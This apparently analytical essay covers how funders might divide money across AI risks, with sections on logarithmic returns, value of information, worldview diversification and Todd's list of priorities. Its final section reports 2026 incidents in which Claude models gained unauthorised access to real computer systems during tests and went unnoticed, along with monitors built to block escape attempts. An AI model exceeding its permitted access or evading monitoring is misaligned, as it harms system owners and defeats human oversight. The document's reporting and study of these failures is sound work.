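The best division of 10 units brings a benefit of 16.7. Spending everything on misalignment would bring 14.4, and dividing the money equally would be only slightly better, at 14.7. Leaving out fraud and dividing the money between the other two problems would reduce the benefit by only 0.2%, so a funder could reasonably skip a small problem if starting a new programme would take a lot of staff time.

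A logarithm is a fair model of the returns to effort in many fields. Cotton-Barratt argues for a "law of logarithmic returns" in areas with many different problems. Researchers tend to solve the easiest problems first, so each doubling of resources produces roughly the same amount of progress. For example, spending on developing new medicines has grown exponentially, while the number that American regulators approve each year has risen roughly in a straight line. He expects the law to fail in very new fields, where returns may be higher, and in nearly exhausted ones, where they may be lower. Some AI risk areas are very new, so the model may undervalue early work on them.

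Small donors can collectively behave like one large donor. *Dialogue on donation splitting* notes that they might all choose the same organisation and give it more than it can use well. In the example, if 100,000 people each gave £1,000 to misalignment, they would achieve 14.4 instead of 16.7. They could avoid this without splitting their own gifts if they could see what others had given. After the first £100 million, another pound for misalignment would prevent £0.55 of harm, while a pound for pandemics would still prevent £3, so the next donor should give everything to pandemics. Giving What We Can similarly recommends judging each charity by how much it improves the world's overall mix of projects and giving the whole donation to the best one.

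### When nobody knows which problem is largest

Now suppose the funder is sure of the figure for fraud, but thinks it equally likely that misalignment has a figure of 6 and pandemics 3, or the reverse. Each then has an expected figure of 4.5. A foundation with £100 million should give £48.5 million to each of them and £3 million to fraud. Someone with £1,000 can give it all to either misalignment or pandemics, since the two are equally good in expectation and the uncertainty is no reason to split the money.

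Both the small donor and the foundation would benefit from finding out which problem is larger. EA Forum's *Value of information* defines the value of information as how much additional information improves a decision, which depends on how likely the information is to change the decision and how much better the new choice would be. The small donor should pay up to £250 for a definitive answer, because the remaining £750 would then do as much good as £1,000 would have done without it. The foundation should pay up to about £6.5 million. A serious study costs more than £250, so small donors have to rely on research that larger funders pay for.

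*A general treatment of the moral value of information* gives a simple formula:

value = (number of uses × chance of changing your mind × gain from changing it) − cost

The foundation in the previous section chose fraud and never learned that work on cyberattacks would prevent £30 million more harm each year. Suppose a study of cyberattacks used money that would otherwise have prevented £1 million of harm. If the foundation used the findings for only one year, the study would need more than a 1 in 30 chance of correcting the mistake to be worthwhile. If it used them for five years, a chance above 1 in 150 would be enough.

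This can also justify choosing the less familiar of two projects. Askell (2017), in *The Moral Value of Information*, points out that estimates based on little evidence are less resilient, meaning that new evidence is more likely to change them. Funders usually prefer the project with more evidence behind it, but in *Evidence Neutrality and the Moral Value of Information* (2019), Askell argues that they should prefer the less-studied one when the expected benefits are equal, because they will learn more from it.

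That reasoning fits some AI risks better than others. A company that pays for new defences against hacking can test them within weeks. But a funder could spend ten years supporting research on preventing coups, see no coup, and still not know whether the research had helped.

### Money for different worldviews

Further research can't settle every disagreement about priorities, because funders could agree on every fact about AI and still rank the risks differently. A funder who cares mainly about people alive today might put fraud and job losses near the top. Another who gives great weight to future generations might put extinction first, and a third who believes AI systems can suffer might choose AI welfare.

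In *Worldview diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) proposed that a large funder put significant resources behind each worldview it finds highly plausible. A worldview is a broad set of assumptions about what matters and how to improve it. He compared the result to an agreement people might reach behind a "veil of ignorance", before they knew which values they would hold.

Karnofsky was writing for Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which still follows this policy. Its *Worldview Diversification* lists four worldviews that guide its grants: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. The funder mainly argues that these have no common scale. Work against factory farming could look far more cost-effective than global health programmes if animal suffering matters even a little, but it is worthless if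 animal suffering doesn't matter at all.

Coefficient Giving also diversifies for practical reasons. The best opportunities under each worldview soon run out, and experience in several areas lets the organisation change direction quickly. It acknowledges that a philanthropist can't go bankrupt in the way an investor can, so fear of losing a bet is a poor reason to diversify. It also thinks smaller donors, and donors with strong convictions, can sensibly focus on one area.

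The policy can waste money if the share for each worldview never changes. Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, considers a funder who gives each cause a fixed amount every year. The table adapts the argument to two AI risks, with invented figures for what the last £1 million in each budget achieves.

| | Fraud budget | Pandemic budget |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | Prevents 10,000 frauds | Cuts the risk by 2 in a million |
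| Year 2 | Prevents 4,000 frauds | Cuts the risk by 5 in a million |

By leaving the budgets alone in both years, the funder treats a one-in-a-million cut in pandemic risk as worth at least as much as preventing 5,000 frauds in year 1, but no more than preventing 800 in year 2. Moving £1 million from pandemics to fraud in year 1, and £1 million from fraud to pandemics in year 2, would prevent 6,000 more frauds and cut pandemic risk by a further 3 in a million, which is better by the standards of both worldviews.

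Sempere accepts that letting the worldviews trade money could fix this, but sees it as a patch. The terms would depend on how stubbornly each side bargained. He would prefer the funder to estimate how much it values progress in one area compared with another. In 2023 he thought better estimates would cost Open Philanthropy less than $10 million, though he conceded that methods for estimating the value of more speculative work were still very rudimentary.

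The lack of a common scale doesn't justify fixed budgets, because the trade is a gain by each worldview's own standard. It is a stronger objection to Sempere's preferred remedy, which requires the funder to choose a single exchange rate. The funder could get much of the gain without one by letting each team save and borrow. The pandemic team could then hold back £1 million for year 2, and the fraud team could spend £1 million early. Both teams would need to predict next year's opportunities, though, which may be difficult when AI is changing quickly.

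### Concentrating while watching the other risks

In a mixed procedure, planners put most of their effort into the present constraint, spend a little on monitoring the other risks, and decide in advance what conditions would make them switch. Unlike in Goldratt's method, they look for the next constraint while still working on the current one.

A foundation with £100 million a year might spend £85 million on misalignment and £13 million on two other promising areas. The remaining £2 million would give ten more risks £200,000 each, enough for someone to follow the research, talk to specialists and update a rough estimate of what more money could do. The foundation could then write down rules such as these:

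- If any indicator for a monitored risk reaches its warning level, pay for a full investigation within a month.
- If two independent reviews find that the next £1 million would do at least 50% more good elsewhere, move a fifth of next year's grants.
- If other funders double their spending on misalignment, recalculate its marginal value before renewing any grant.

The 50% margin allows for what is lost by switching. Specialists take time to hire, and ending a grant early can break up a team that took years to build. A foundation that switched for a 5% gain could easily lose more than it gained, especially if the estimates reversed a year later.

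Setting conditions early also makes them harder to explain away. After five years of work on misalignment, most of the foundation's staff would have built careers in the subject and might find reasons to doubt any review that favoured another risk.

Frequent switching may deter people from joining a field, because its main funder could leave next year. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic cause selection* describes a compromise. When the organisation starts a fund, it commits to several years of grants, which helps it attract good staff and encourages the groups it supports to plan ambitiously. It then reviews each fund periodically, since a promising cause may later become crowded with other funders. An AI risk could change well before a multi-year commitment ends, so a funder might also keep some money free for emergencies.

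### What a search for agreement leaves out

Another way to divide effort is to choose projects that look good to people who disagree. In 2026 Benjamin Todd, in *What would actually reduce AI risk*, took this approach. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers. He looks for measures that help, or at least do little harm, according to many perspectives, then asks which are most neglected relative to their potential benefit, especially in the most dangerous scenarios. His eleven priorities are:

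| Priority | Example |
|---|---|
| Speed up alignment and control research | Use weaker AIs to monitor a stronger one. |
| Make AI's abilities clear | Have an outside body test new models and publish the results. |
| Set red lines and plan for emergencies | Design chips that people can switch off remotely. |
| Prepare for an international slowdown | Work out how countries could check compliance. |
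| Maintain a balance of power | Test models for secret loyalty to one person. |
| Secure the laboratories | Make advanced models harder to steal. |
| Prevent the worst engineered pandemics | Look for new diseases in waste water. |
| Prepare for problems after human-level AI | Develop rules for digital minds and the use of space. |
| Use AI to help with all of this | Have computing power ready for safety work. |
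| Inform and train more people | Recruit technical experts into government. |
| Improve the list | Study which measures might backfire. |

The list covers many factors, but Todd names bottlenecks within it. He thinks engineering and operations are rapidly becoming the constraint on alignment research, and that governments have an especially pressing shortage of people who understand the technology. The last of the eleven priorities is to gather information about the other ten.

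The filter removes the boldest proposals, including an indefinite international pause, a race to beat China, a single government project and the open release of every model. Each has serious supporters, but many other people would consider it harmful. Removing these proposals can be a serious mistake if one of the contested views is right. The table compares two invented policies under three equally likely views of AI risk.

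| Policy | View A | View B | View C | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested | +90 | −15 | −15 | +20 |
| Widely acceptable | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

Todd's filter would rule out the contested policy, even though its average benefit is twice as high. MIRI's researchers would see a worldwide halt as a similar case. If takeover is over 90% likely without a halt, wastewater monitoring and better security would leave most of the danger in place.

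The filter helps by avoiding contested policies, which attract opponents. If opponents halved a contested policy's chance of adoption, its expected benefit would fall to that of the acceptable policy, and the two sides would have spent a good deal of money cancelling each other out. Several of the acceptable measures would also make a bolder one easier later. For example, a pause requires a way to check that other countries are complying, which Todd wants people to develop now.

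The result also depends on whose views the filter includes. Todd looked for agreement among the people he most respects in the field, but a broader group would not agree on some of his priorities. Someone who wants the United States to build superintelligence as fast as possible would object to preparing a slowdown. Nielsen, who fears that alignment research speeds up dangerous progress, might object to the first item.

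Todd set out to reduce loss of control, concentration of power and engineered pandemics in particular, so his list was unlikely to include discrimination, loss of privacy or environmental harm, regardless of the filter. He also doesn't say how much effort each priority should get, though his figures could help with that. He estimates that thousands of people work full-time on the measures in the list, but only tens on preparing for the problems that would follow human-level AI. If returns are roughly logarithmic, another ten people would make a much larger difference in the smaller group, provided useful work can start this early.

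### Anthropic moves its engineers

Anthropic reallocated staff and paused work several times in 2026. Some of these changes followed the incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. But the transfer of about 150 product engineers began months before the company knew of the incidents. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented the transfer as new, which makes it look like a response to them.

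The table summarises the account that Anthropic published on 31 August. A training environment here is a set of tasks for reinforcement learning.

| What Anthropic did | Why | Position at the end of August |
|---|---|---|
| From April, moved engineers and some researchers to security and related work, and paused most new product features | Its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. | Most teams had met the conditions for returning by early summer. |
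| In April, froze changes to its training environments for about a month | Faults were appearing faster than staff could fix them. | The freeze was over, and faulty environments returned only after repair. |
| After the incidents, paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly its own | It had relied too much on one layer of protection. | Both had resumed under stricter rules. |
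| After the incidents, paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks | It needed a monitor that could detect and block escape attempts. | Most training had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained paused. |

Anthropic's security team had three reasons for the April transfer: the company's Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its staff were using far more autonomous agents, and it was adding new computer systems quickly. The company treated security as a single goal that could override other work, including research, and set strict conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its previous work. This closely resembles the mixed procedure of concentrating temporarily on one constraint, with an agreed way to stop.

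The company did not quantify the downsides of these changes, but some are clear. Customers waited longer for new features, and researchers left the teams that train new models. Less obviously, pausing the outside evaluations meant that for a time independent testers could learn less about how well unreleased models could hack.

Anthropic writes that the April effort missed evaluations, above all those run by outside organisations. It monitored some high-risk tests as they happened, but for most it only ran automated checks on a sample of the records afterwards. According to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office, which draws on the company's answers, the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

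The first incident happened in the same month that Anthropic made security its main priority, which suggests that the company should have spent a small part of that effort checking the neighbouring area. Automated checks on all the test records would probably have taken far less work than moving 150 engineers. The priority itself may still have been right, since the company also had to protect its models from theft, and its internal security played no part in the incidents it reported in July.

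Better monitoring would have found the incidents sooner but would not have explained why the models behaved as they did. In a follow-up in September, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of such severe misalignment. It has since added a test in which a model must solve a security puzzle with no permitted solution, to see whether it stops or breaks the rules.
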